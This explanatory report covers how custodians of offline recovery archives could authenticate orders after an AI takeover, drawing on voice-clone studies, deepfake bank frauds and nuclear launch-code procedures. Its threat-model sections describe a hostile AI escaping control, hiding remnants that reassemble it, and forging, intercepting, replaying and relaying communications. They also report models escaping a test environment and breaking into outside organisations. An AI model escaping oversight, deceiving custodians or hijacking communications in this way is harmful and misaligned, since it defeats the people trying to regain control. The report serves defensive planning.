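# Authenticating orders to open or reconnect recovery archives when communications may be forged by AI

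## What is a recovery archive, and how could a hostile AI interfere with orders sent to it?

A recovery archive is an offline store of known-good software, hardware and instructions from which people could rebuild trustworthy computing after a disaster. Here, the disaster is an artificial intelligence (AI) system escaping human control and taking over much of the world's computer and telephone networks. The people guarding the archive, its custodians, would need an instruction to unseal it and put it to use. This instruction is called an activation order, and the person or body entitled to give it is the issuing authority. An AI that controls the networks and can imitate voices, video and documents could send a false order, so custodians need a way to tell genuine orders from false ones that does not depend on how a message looks or sounds.

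Companies already keep backups in vaults to protect against fire and ransomware. A recovery archive has to hold more than backups, because after an AI takeover the machines used to read them might also be compromised. No published rules for such an archive seem to exist, so one has to infer its contents from what a rebuilding crew would need. It would include clean copies of operating systems and of compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into something a machine can run. It would also include control software for power stations, waterworks and telephone exchanges, spare computers and network equipment bought before the takeover, and many printed documents, because the crew would have no other way to look things up.

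The archive stays offline because anything connected to a network can be changed through it. A backup that updates every night will copy any corruption along with everything else, whereas a disc in a locked room can be changed only by someone who enters the room. The drawback of keeping the archive offline is that its contents become outdated.

A national cybersecurity agency, a grid operator, an army signals unit or a national library might keep such an archive. Its custodians would know a lot about the archive but little about conditions outside it. They could not see for themselves whether the AI was still running or which site was ready for clean machines, so someone elsewhere has to decide when to open or reconnect the archive and send them an order.

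### The emergency around the archive

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a plan for the kind of emergency in which an archive would matter. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An archive is useful only if control can be regained, and in that case the work falls into three stages.

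In the first stage, containment, authorities cut the AI off from what it needs to run and spread, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and the power supply. This might mean isolating one facility in a mild incident, but in the worst class of incident it means shutting down power and production on a scale that would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The AI may survive containment, but it can no longer act freely. In the second stage, threat neutralization, defenders get rid of whatever is left of it. The third stage, recovery, restores government, digital infrastructure, finance and supply chains, and an archive would be used at this stage.

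Gruetzemacher insists on the order of these stages because relaxing containment before neutralizing the threat "resets the clock" to the conditions that made containment necessary. In one of the paper's examples, an AI splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many household devices before it is contained, and leaves behind a small program that monitors news articles and communications. When these indicate that the world is relaxing its containment measures, the program reassembles the AI, which now has the experience of one failed attempt. An order to reconnect an archive is the sort of signal such a program would monitor for, so even a genuine order, if sent openly, could trigger the AI's reassembly.

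Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. Gruetzemacher says recovery can begin once the threat is contained, though it goes much better once the threat is gone. Replacing the network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the threat is gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. A stock of clean equipment would make replacement slightly more plausible, at least for a few essential systems.

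The harm a false activation order can do depends largely on whether it asks for opening or reconnection. Opening means unsealing the archive and using its contents on machines that stay offline. Reconnection means joining the archive, or machines built from it, to an outside network. Suppose an archive holds clean control software for a city's water pumps. Engineers ordered to open it load a copy onto a spare controller in a closed room and get it working. If the order turns out to be false, they have broken a seal and shown the contents to everyone present, but that damage is mostly repairable. If they are ordered to reconnect, they wire that controller into the city's network. If a remnant of the AI is still in the network, it could corrupt the controller at once, and if the engineers have also connected the archive itself, they may lose the last clean copy too. Reconnection should therefore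 probably happen in stages and require more than a valid code.

### What existing plans say about checking orders

They say very little about authenticating orders. Gruetzemacher suggests, in half a sentence, that restarting the power supply after a shutdown should require physical authentication by two people. This is the right kind of safeguard, but the paper leaves aside how to detect and verify incidents, and it has no procedure for verifying orders.

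RAND, an American policy research institute, has published two relevant works. One of them, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), discusses planning for how to detect a loss of control, escalate the response and contain the system. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers rehearse their escalation protocols and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. None of the recommendations in RAND's published summary covers how someone receiving an emergency order would know it was genuine.

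*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times, with current and former officials and policy analysts playing the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading worldwide. Players in all four runs wanted backups to which they could reset critical infrastructure. In one run, they also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need a separate, trusted means of communication. The custodians of a recovery archive face both needs at once, because they hold the backups and must be able to trust the orders to use them. Players' remarks in a short game are not evidence of what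 an AI could do, but they suggest that people with experience of government notice this problem quite quickly. The exercise report lists trusted communications as something to acquire but does not propose a design.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warning levels for governments and companies. The scale ends roughly where the custodians' job would start, at the level where corrective measures no longer work.

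### The adversary

Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then found three cases of its own models breaking into outside organizations. Controlling a country's telephone network would be much harder. But custodians should prepare for an opponent that could do it, because they have to settle their procedure years ahead and one built for a weaker opponent won't help.

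Internet engineers have had a standard way of describing a strong opponent since Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*. As Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions*, quote it, the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel, while the computers at the two ends are presumed sound. Carried over to an archive, control of the channel comes to six powers:

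- Reading: the AI sees every message that crosses a network, including past orders, rehearsals and whatever the custodians reply.
- Forging: it composes an order that the issuing authority never gave and sends it in the authority's name, with a cloned voice if that helps.
- Altering: it changes a genuine order on the way, so that "open" becomes "reconnect".
- Blocking: it stops a genuine order from arriving.
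- Delaying: it holds a genuine order back and releases it later, when the authority has perhaps changed its mind.
- Replaying: it records a genuine order and sends it again, for instance an order from a rehearsal two years ago.

The AI can do more harm by combining these powers. If a custodian doubts an order and phones the issuing authority to confirm it, the AI may intercept the call and answer in the right voice. If the AI has held back an order and the authority then cancels it, the AI can block the cancellation and deliver the order.

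An archive cannot rely on the engineers' other assumption, that the ends of the channel are sound. The custodian's phone and office computer are connected devices that an attacker could compromise, and the 2003 guidelines call protection "extraordinarily difficult" once an attacker has compromised an end. The ends of this channel therefore have to be people working from paper, or machines that have never been connected to a network.

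No procedure would work against an opponent with no limits, so we assume that the AI does not know the contents of sealed packages and does not control everyone involved. Either assumption could be false. The AI could already know a sealed secret number if someone generated it on a compromised computer. It may well deceive, bribe or threaten some of the people in the chain. If it controls the issuing authority, its orders will pass every test of origin, because they do come from that authority.

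Vermeer and Heitzenrater give some support for drawing the line here. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they argue that even a superintelligent system remains subject to limits of computation, information theory and physics. In their example, two people exchange messages while an AI named AIvan tries to intercept them. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, the pair take their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals, change to stronger algorithms and finally use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The example is about keeping a message secret, while custodians care more about where a message came from, but both depend mainly on the offline key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also think that an AI's attempts at persuasion could fail or be discovered, especially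 where several people must approve an action. They present all this as a hypothesis, which nobody has tested against a superintelligence.

### Keys, tags, signatures and quorums

Most of the tools against such an opponent are old, and the ideas behind them are simple.

A secret key is random information known only to the sender and the receiver. If they exchange it before the emergency, it is a pre-shared secret. If it then stays in a closed package that the custodians open only to check an order, it is a sealed authenticator.

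An authentication tag is a short number that the sender computes from the order and the secret key. For example, the order "open archive 4" might have the tag 71826. The custodians repeat the calculation with their own copy of the key and compare the result with the tag they received. If the AI changed the 4 to a 7, the two numbers would almost certainly differ, and the AI cannot work out the correct new tag without the key.

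A digital signature does a similar job with two keys instead of one. The issuing authority signs orders with a private key that it keeps secret, and custodians check the signature with a matching public key. A thief who robs the custodians gets nothing that could be used to sign an order. But the calculation is far too long to do by hand, so the custodians need a computer they can trust. They also need to be sure that nobody has replaced the public key.

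A quorum is the minimum number of authorized people who must agree or take part. Of these tools, only a quorum addresses the problem of a corrupt or frightened official, because the AI would have to win over or intimidate several people at once.

Tags and signatures let custodians detect forged or altered orders. To prevent replay, the sender also puts a serial number into the order before computing the tag, and the custodians refuse any number they have already seen. An expiry date helps against delay if the custodians have a reliable calendar and clock. None of these measures prevents blocking, and the archive stays shut if the order never arrives.

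### Always and never

Custodians can fail in two ways. In a false activation, they obey an order that the issuing authority did not give. In a failed activation, they never receive a genuine order or do not carry it out.

People who design controls for nuclear weapons have faced the same dilemma for some seventy years. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a US Senate committee, calls it the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be available on a proper order, even after a devastating attack, and must never be used accidentally or without authorization. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Feaver gives the example of pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain conditions. An enemy can then no longer paralyse the arsenal by killing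 the president, but a confused or disobedient commander becomes more dangerous. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain that for pre-delegation to work when all contact is lost, the commander must hold everything needed to give a legitimate order, and so must be able to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain of command. A custodian who could open an archive alone would be in much the same position.

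Requiring an order to arrive by two routes makes forgery harder but also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that orders can come by courier and by radio. On each route, independently, the AI has a 10 per cent chance of passing off a forgery, and a genuine order has a 10 per cent chance of not getting through. If the custodians act on either message alone, an AI that tries both routes causes a false activation 19 per cent of the time, and a genuine order sent by both routes fails 1 per cent of the time. If they require both messages, the AI causes a false activation 1 per cent of the time, and a genuine order fails 19 per cent of the time.

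The trade-off is not always so exact. Going from a four-digit code to an eight-digit one cuts the chance of a lucky guess from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, and takes the custodians only a few more seconds. Feaver says that earlier generations found improvements to nuclear command that did not sharpen the dilemma, but he denies that any single balance is best. The right balance depends on circumstances, and an archive's differ from a missile crew's. Custodians may have hours or days where the crew has minutes, so they can use slower checks, although a city without water cannot wait indefinitely. They also face an opponent that gains from either error. An AI that controls the networks would probably find it easier to block an order than to forge one, so it would benefit if the archive were very hard to activate.

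The balance can differ between the two kinds of order. A false opening breaks a seal and reduces secrecy somewhat, so there is a case for leaning towards "always" and accepting a modest risk of being fooled. A single mistaken reconnection could hand over the last clean copy, so custodians should lean hard the other way.

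## Can a custodian recognise a forged voice or video?

A custodian probably can't recognise a forged voice or video reliably enough to act on that judgement. In experiments, people take many cloned voices for real ones and many real voices for fakes, so a custodian who judged orders by ear would risk both false activation and failed activation. Video is not much safer. The usual extra checks, such as ringing the caller back, stop ordinary fraudsters, but most of them work only if the attacker does not control the telephone network.

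### How often listeners are wrong

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 US residents with a commercial service, ElevenLabs, using only two recordings of each person. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener gave that answer only 11 per cent of the time, so listeners were not simply answering "same person" to every pair. In a separate test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They did only slightly better than chance.

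Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, set the same real-or-fake task as an online game. Their 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements on real speech and on fakes from 138 systems. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked, which a custodian on a live call could not. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, had about 4,100 US adults each judge a single recording or transcript, such as a scam call from a sister in distress. The table takes the error rates for this experiment from the researchers' own summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*.

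| Experiment | Fake voices not identified as fake | Real voices not identified as real |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 33% |
| Müller and Choong | 29% | 36% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 30% | 54–76% |

Errors on real voices matter as much to an archive as errors on fakes, because a custodian who mistakes a real official's voice for a fake leaves the archive shut. These errors also seem to be becoming more common. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021 and found that accuracy on fakes had barely changed, while accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. They think people hear flaws as well as they used to but have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. Warning custodians about deepfakes might therefore make them reject more genuine orders as well as more forgeries, without making them better at telling the two apart.

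An attacker can also try more than once. Suppose each forged call has a 39 per cent chance of passing, as in the first row of the table, and the AI rings three custodians who do not consult each other. If their judgements are independent, at least one will believe the call about 77 per cent of the time.

Heiding and colleagues also asked people whether they would do what the caller wanted, and 16.5 per cent answered yes or were unsure. For the cloned voice of a sister in distress, the figure was 36 per cent. These answers were self-reported. Nobody handed over any money, and people surprised by a real call might be more or less likely to comply. The best predictor of the answers was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought the voice was AI. So a custodian might suspect that a voice is AI and still comply.

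*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) offers some idea of why listeners go wrong. Its 22 participants judged 16 scam-style clips and got only 37.5 per cent right, worse than chance. The figure itself means little because the sample was so small and the AI voices were stock voices instead of clones. But the participants also explained their answers, relying heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices often reproduced. Many were fairly confident when they were wrong.

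### Would it help to know the speaker, or to practise?

Custodians might do better than most of these listeners, who were judging strangers, if they know the person giving the order. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* acknowledges this limit in its own experiments. It notes that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools a stranger may not fool them. It also notes that people are error-prone with voices they know only slightly, which would include a custodian who has met a minister twice at rehearsals. A custodian who has worked beside the issuing authority for ten years might do a good deal better, but it would be unwise to design a procedure that depends on that familiarity.

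Practice helps a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game learned after each answer whether they were right. They scored 67 per cent over their first five rounds, and those who played more than 15 rounds scored 71 per cent, with no further gain after about 20 rounds. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

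Results for faces vary more. The review *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites one experiment in which people correctly sorted real from AI-generated faces 48 per cent of the time, or 59 per cent after training, and a much larger one in which 50,444 people spotted 76 per cent of synthetic photographs. The quality of the fakes probably explains much of the gap. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with exceptional memories for faces beat 381 ordinary participants, so an archive could choose its custodians partly for this talent. In *Is this real?*, people did no better than chance on still faces but did better on video, where movement gave them more cues. That is mildly encouraging for video calls, but it holds only for the fakes in that experiment, and an attacker would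 presumably make better ones.

### Detection software

Software can detect forged voices more accurately than people can. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5 per cent of the time, against 68.7 per cent for the players. But they had trained it partly on public data, and most of the fakes in the game came from public collections, so the game did not properly test it on unfamiliar forgeries. They cite earlier research showing that detectors perform poorly on methods missing from their training. Even in the game, accuracy fell to about 84 per cent on fakes from speech systems built like large language models. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes reliable detection as largely unresolved, because developers keep producing new cloning methods.

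In *Is this real?*, an algorithm did worse than people at telling real videos from fake ones, and tended to label real videos as fake. A different algorithm easily beat people on still faces.

An archive's custodians would face a harder case than any of these tests. If the AI had a copy of their detector, it could make thousands of versions of a forged order, run them through the detector and send only one that passed. The custodians could keep the detector secret and offline, but then it would miss the updates it needs to recognise new kinds of fakes. If they connected it to receive updates, the AI could tamper with it.

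### Two frauds and the checks they lacked

In February 2026, fraudsters took about €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). La Verità's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* reports that Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Intesa's chief executive, though not from the chief executive's usual number. The sender said that Intesa wanted to buy a foreign bank and had to do so through Fideuram to avoid a leak, and that a lawyer would be in touch. This sounded plausible because another deal had collapsed after leaks a few months earlier.

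The supposed lawyer then rang, using a cloned voice of a real partner at a large law firm. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* reports that the chairman knew the real partner. Eleven documents followed, including a confidentiality agreement and a power of attorney that the chief executive had apparently signed. On the same day, someone posing as Fideuram's own chief executive told its head of treasury to expect a call from the chairman about urgent, confidential transfers. The chairman called, and the money went out, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and raised the alarm, and authorities recovered about €53 million.

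La Verità identifies the missing check as a call to the real chief executive or lawyer. The treasury also needed its own check. The chairman was a non-executive with no operational role, so a rule that payments require an order from someone entitled to give one might have stopped the transfers even if everyone had believed the voices. To bank staff, the order would have looked well supported by a message, a voice, signed papers and a warning from a second executive, but all of these came from the same fraudsters. Custodians could easily make the same mistake if they counted how many messages agreed with an order without asking whether one attacker could have sent them all.

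In the best-known earlier case, from 2024, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, according to Arsen's *Deepfake Fraud in Financial Services*. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, adds that everyone else on the call was a deepfake. Having several people on a call therefore adds no safety when one attacker can fake them all. Deloitte's *Trust under Pressure* appears to describe the same fraud, and says the employee was sceptical of the request and asked for a video call. If so, the employee did try to check the request, but on a call the fraudsters controlled. The missing check was to contact the finance chief or head office by a route the fraudsters had not provided.

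### Ringing back, personal questions and passphrases

Calling back on a number already on file would probably have stopped both frauds. Xavier recommends this kind of check, called out-of-band verification, in which someone confirms a request through a separate channel. It works because the attacker would have to compromise both channels at once, and criminals who send a message from a strange number do not usually control the real executive's phone line.

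An AI that controls the telephone network can intercept a custodian's call even if the custodian dials the correct number from a printed list. Scammers already do something similar on a small scale. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) describes scammers who hijack a person's social media account and then call a relative in that person's cloned voice. If the relative calls back through the account to check, the scammer answers, still using the clone. Switching from telephone to email or video does not help if the AI also controls the networks that carry them, but visiting the person would.

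A personal question is harder for a forger to answer. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the fraudster did not know the answer and could not find it out during the call.

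The AI may have read years of the official's email and listened through nearby phones, in which case few memories the official shares with the custodian would be private. If the AI didn't know the answer to the custodian's question, it could call the real official in the custodian's voice while the custodian waited, ask the same question, and repeat the answer to the custodian a few seconds later. It could blame the delay on a bad line. This is called a relay attack, and it defeats any question the real official would be willing to answer by phone.

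The usual advice to families is to agree on a spoken codeword, as Entrepreneur's *Your next scam call could sound exactly like your child* suggests. This is better than a question about the past, because people can choose a word at random, agree on it face to face and never type it into anything. Until someone says it aloud, the AI can only guess. But a spoken passphrase has three weaknesses:

- It works safely only once. After the official has said it on a line that the AI can hear, the AI can say it too.
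- The AI can coax it out early, by ringing the official in a custodian's voice and asking for the passphrase "as a test".
- It has no connection to the content of the order. If the official says the passphrase and then "open archive 4", the AI can let the passphrase through and change the rest to "reconnect archive 4".

A list of phrases, each used only once, would remove the first weakness, and a rule that officials never give a phrase to someone who calls them would reduce the second. The third would remain because the phrase that proves who is speaking is separate from the words that give the order.

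### Sensors that look for a living speaker

Another approach is to measure something that a loudspeaker cannot easily copy, such as the vibration of a speaker's throat. *VoxAnchor* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points a small radar at the throat and compares the vibrations with the recorded sound, word by word. If someone has edited the recording or played a clone through a loudspeaker, the two do not match. In experiments, the system had an equal error rate of 0.017, which means that when it was set to wrongly accept forgeries and wrongly reject real speech at the same rate, that rate was 1.7 per cent.

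That is far better than people manage, but the result depends on a trusted sensor. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker can feed in false sound but cannot touch the radar or its data, and they exclude an attacker who replaces both streams with a matching pair. An order to an archive comes from far away, so the radar would sit beside the official and send its readings to the custodian over the network, where the AI could replace both the readings and the voice. Han and colleagues' device issues a token to authenticate each session, which could help, but the custodian would then be relying on the token and whatever secret protects it. The radar would work as designed if the official and the custodian were in the same room, but the custodian would have little need for it there because they could already see who was talking.

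VoxAnchor also checks what someone said but not who said it. An accomplice could pass the check by reading the AI's script aloud, because the throat vibrations would be genuine.

### A secret hidden in the sound of a call

*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for a shared secret key instead of judging the caller's voice. The two people exchange the key offline beforehand, and during an ordinary call the caller's telephone proves to the receiver's that it holds the key.

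The method is a challenge and response. The receiver's telephone sends the caller's telephone a challenge, typically a random number not used before. The caller's telephone computes an authentication tag from the number and the key, and sends the tag back for the receiver's telephone to check. A recording of an earlier call fails this check because the challenge has changed.

CallShield hides these messages in the speech as changes too slight for people to notice. It divides the sound into 40-millisecond slices and puts one bit, a 0 or a 1, into each, which gives 25 bits a second. A 128-bit number therefore takes about five seconds to send, before any allowance for errors. Before error correction, only 67 per cent of messages arrive intact even on a clean line, so the system adds extra bits to correct mistakes and resends messages that fail. The whole exchange takes four messages and an average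 of 63 seconds. In tests it succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time on clean sound and over 95 per cent under common distortions, and it never accepted a caller who lacked the key.

A minute is a short delay for custodians who may have hours to decide. But Rabhi and colleagues designed CallShield against scammers, and they assume that the attacker has not compromised the telephone companies and cannot hijack a call in progress. An AI that controlled the network could wait for the real official to ring, let the hidden exchange succeed and then replace the official's words with cloned speech. The tag shows that a telephone holding the key took part in the call, but it does not authenticate the order that the custodian hears. The AI might also break into either telephone and steal the key, since both are connected devices.

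Custodians could close the first gap by having the sender compute the tag from the words of the order as well as the challenge. They could close the second by keeping the key on paper or on a machine that has never been online. They would then not need to hide anything in the sound, and the sender could read out the order and its tag in any voice or send both in Morse code. CallShield's security already comes entirely from the shared key, so a stranger who had the key would pass, and even the real official would need it.

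## How do nuclear forces check an order with sealed codes?

Nuclear forces put a secret code in the order, and the crew who receive it compare that code with a copy already in their safe. They barely rely on the sender's voice, rank or name. Much of the United States' procedure is public, although the details are secret and some accounts disagree. An order passes from the president to a command centre and then to the crews, and a different code protects each step.

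### From the president to the command centre

Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the “Football” That Follows the President Everywhere* quotes a declassified memo in which President Kennedy asked what he would say to the Pentagon to launch a strike, and how the person who received his instructions would verify them. The president or a military aide now carries a laminated card for this purpose, nicknamed the biscuit.

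*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a check in which a duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president breaks open the card and gives the matching response. CallShield also uses a challenge and response, but there a telephone computes the answer, while here a person reads it from a card. A correct answer shows only that the speaker has the current card, so a thief who had it could also pass the check.

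A thief with the president's card still could not launch anything directly, because the card only confirms identity. The command centres alone hold the codes that crews need, according to Blair (2018) in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, calls it a common misconception that the president holds "the nuclear codes".

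*U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) lists several people who might receive the president's decision and have it relayed to the forces, including the defence secretary, the colonel on duty at the Pentagon and an officer aboard a command aircraft. An enemy therefore cannot stop an order by killing or cutting off just one of them, but a forger could try to deceive any of them.

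### From the command centre to the crew

The command centre turns the president's decision into an Emergency Action Message, a coded order of about 150 characters. Knight-Boyle reports that it contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes to unlock the missiles and codes to authenticate the order. Staff could send it within a minute of hearing the decision. It goes straight to the crews, who open a safe, take out a sealed authenticator card and compare its code with the one in the message.

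Two veterans describe these cards, which soldiers called cookies, in *Nuclear Nike Launch Authentication Procedures*. John Federico, who served in the army, recalls a safe with two locks, one for an officer and one for a sergeant. Characters in the message identified the cookie to open, and both people checked the value inside. Dan DeCosta, a retired navy officer, remembers a similar routine on patrol aircraft. The navigator and co-pilot each unlocked one padlock on a metal box, snapped the cards in half and pulled out a slip of paper. Both then wrote down the incoming code and checked it against the slip.

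DeCosta adds that the military nearly always sent these messages unencrypted, over ordinary high-frequency radio. Encryption matters less when a code stays secret until it is sent and the crew will accept it only once, because an eavesdropper normally learns it too late to use it. But an eavesdropper who can also block the message, as an AI in control of the networks could, would have a code that the crew would still accept.

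A matching code shows the crew that the message came from someone with access to the command centre's codes, but not that the president was involved. Blair says crews assume the president was involved, although every code in the order comes from the command centre. An intruder who took over the centre could therefore produce an order whose codes all match without seeing the president's card.

Blair discusses a proposal to require the defence secretary to confirm that an order for first use of nuclear weapons came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. He thinks this would help against a cyberattack that generates false presidential commands. Knight-Boyle objects that it would in effect give unelected officials a veto, and could cause delay or confusion in the chain of command. An archive could avoid much of this difficulty by having no command centre between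 the issuing authority and the custodians. If the authority's members kept the matching codes themselves, custodians could check that an order came from them, and whoever relayed it would not have the codes needed to forge one.

### The second safe on missile submarines

Mel Lyman, a retired US Navy captain, gave an unusually detailed account of submarine procedure in an article for the Naval Submarine League, partly to correct the film *Crimson Tide*. Before October 1997, an order to launch had to pass four checks:

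- The format had to be exact.
- The coded groups had to decode properly into such things as the forces involved, the targets and the strike time.
- The sealed value had to match, bit for bit, the one that two people jointly controlled on board.
- The message had to make sense in the context in which it arrived.

The format check and the decoding would catch a garbled message or a clumsy forgery, but an opponent who had studied enough old messages might learn to pass both. The sealed value is much harder to forge, because studying old messages wouldn't reveal a random number that nobody has yet sent. The last check uses no code and depends on the officers' judgement.

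If the order passed, the captain announced it over the loudspeakers and the executive officer, the second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The weapons crew had to hear both. The officers use different words for exercises and test launches, and no drill ever includes a statement that nuclear weapons have been released. An archive could easily adopt the same rule and never use the wording of a real order in a rehearsal, so that an AI could not record a rehearsal and replay it as a real order.

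In 1992, after the Cold War had ended, a government commission recommended locking a critical component of the submarine launch system in a safe on board. The crew would receive the combination from outside the submarine at the time of launch. The Navy had resisted such locks for years, arguing that they were redundant because a submarine launch already needed so many people. Lyman says the commission did not believe a rogue crew was a danger either. It accepted a little less readiness in return for a lower risk of nuclear war. The extra code would also give the captain a second reason to believe that an order was real.

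The Navy chose the captain's launch key as the component and put the new safes into service on 1 October 1997. The crew now use a value from the Emergency Action Message to derive the combination. The process is classified, and the Navy developed it with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency. If the value is wrong, the safe stays shut, even if the crew are convinced the order is genuine. This leaves less room for human error than having an officer compare two strings of characters, because a frightened officer might misread them as a match.

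The designers also had to keep the new procedure from causing failed launches. It was not allowed to lengthen the message or delay the launch, so the crew work out the combination while other preparations continue. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so a jammed lock does not keep the captain from the key.

Separate organizations create, distribute and install the sealed value and the unlock value, which are together only at the top levels of command. If a clerk copied the sealed cards and sold them, a forger could write an order that passes the comparison, but the crew would derive a wrong combination from it and would not get the key. A forger who bribed someone on the other path could include the correct unlock value, but the order would fail the comparison. If one office printed both values and one van delivered them, a single corrupt clerk or compromised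 computer could defeat both safeguards.

This independence has limits. Both values travel to the submarine in the same message, so anyone who intercepts it gets both. Someone who penetrated the top levels of command could also find them together.

Two groups ashore set the safe's combination, and each knows only half of it, so nobody can sell the whole combination or open the safe alone. But splitting a code in half weakens it against insiders. If a combination had six digits, an outsider would face a million possibilities, but a member of one group would have only a thousand left to try. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a key split this way must be twice as long to give the same protection when one holder is corrupt. Mathematical methods of splitting a secret avoid this problem.

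### Two people, coded locks and five crews

The two-person rule in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Similarly, the second custodian at an archive would have to know how to check an order well enough to notice if the first did it wrong.

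Adding checkers helps less than one might expect. If five people each miss one mistake in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one mistake in 100,000 should get past all of them. But people relax when they expect someone else to check, so their mistakes are not independent. Anderson describes how five checks failed in a row in 2007. Staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were supposed to load a plane with missiles carrying dummy warheads, but six had live ones. The storage schedule was out of date, the ground crew did not look through the inspection windows, nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing with the live missiles. The plane flew to Louisiana, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours.

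A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until they enter the right code. It keeps the crew from acting without an order, but it doesn't show them who sent the order. Anderson traces these locks to a report Kennedy received from his science adviser after the Cuban missile crisis. The adviser described bombers in Germany and Turkey that stood ready to take off with American nuclear weapons and foreign pilots, guarded by one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to Blair, bombers got the locks in 1970, land-based missiles in 1977 and submarines in 1997, where the lock is on the captain's safe instead of the weapons.

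As a further safeguard for land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys at the same moment, and two votes are enough. Knight-Boyle notes that the missiles would fly even if six of the ten officers refused. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the US Air Force, that one crew cannot launch alone and that other crews can override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

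Suppose, for illustration, that each crew has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act on a genuine order and a 1 per cent chance of turning its keys without one. If the crews behave independently, a genuine order fails only when at least four of the five don't act, which happens about once in 2,200 times. At least two crews turn their keys wrongly about once in 1,000 times, and they would still need the unlock code. Both errors are much rarer than with a single crew. Requiring an order to arrive by two routes also makes crews less likely to act on a false order, but it makes a genuine one more likely to fail.

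The voting protects against bad crews but does little against a bad order, because all five crews receive the same message and compare it with codes from the same source. A forged order with the right codes will convince all of them, so the arithmetic of the vote no longer applies.

### Lost cards and a code of zeros

General Hugh Shelton was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, when President Clinton's card went missing around 2000. Shelton explains in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?* that an official was supposed to check the card in person at the White House every 30 days and replace it every four months. On one visit, an aide said that Clinton had the card with him but was in a meeting, so the official decided to check it the following month. A different official went that time and heard the same story. When the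 card was due to be replaced, it turned out to have been missing for months.

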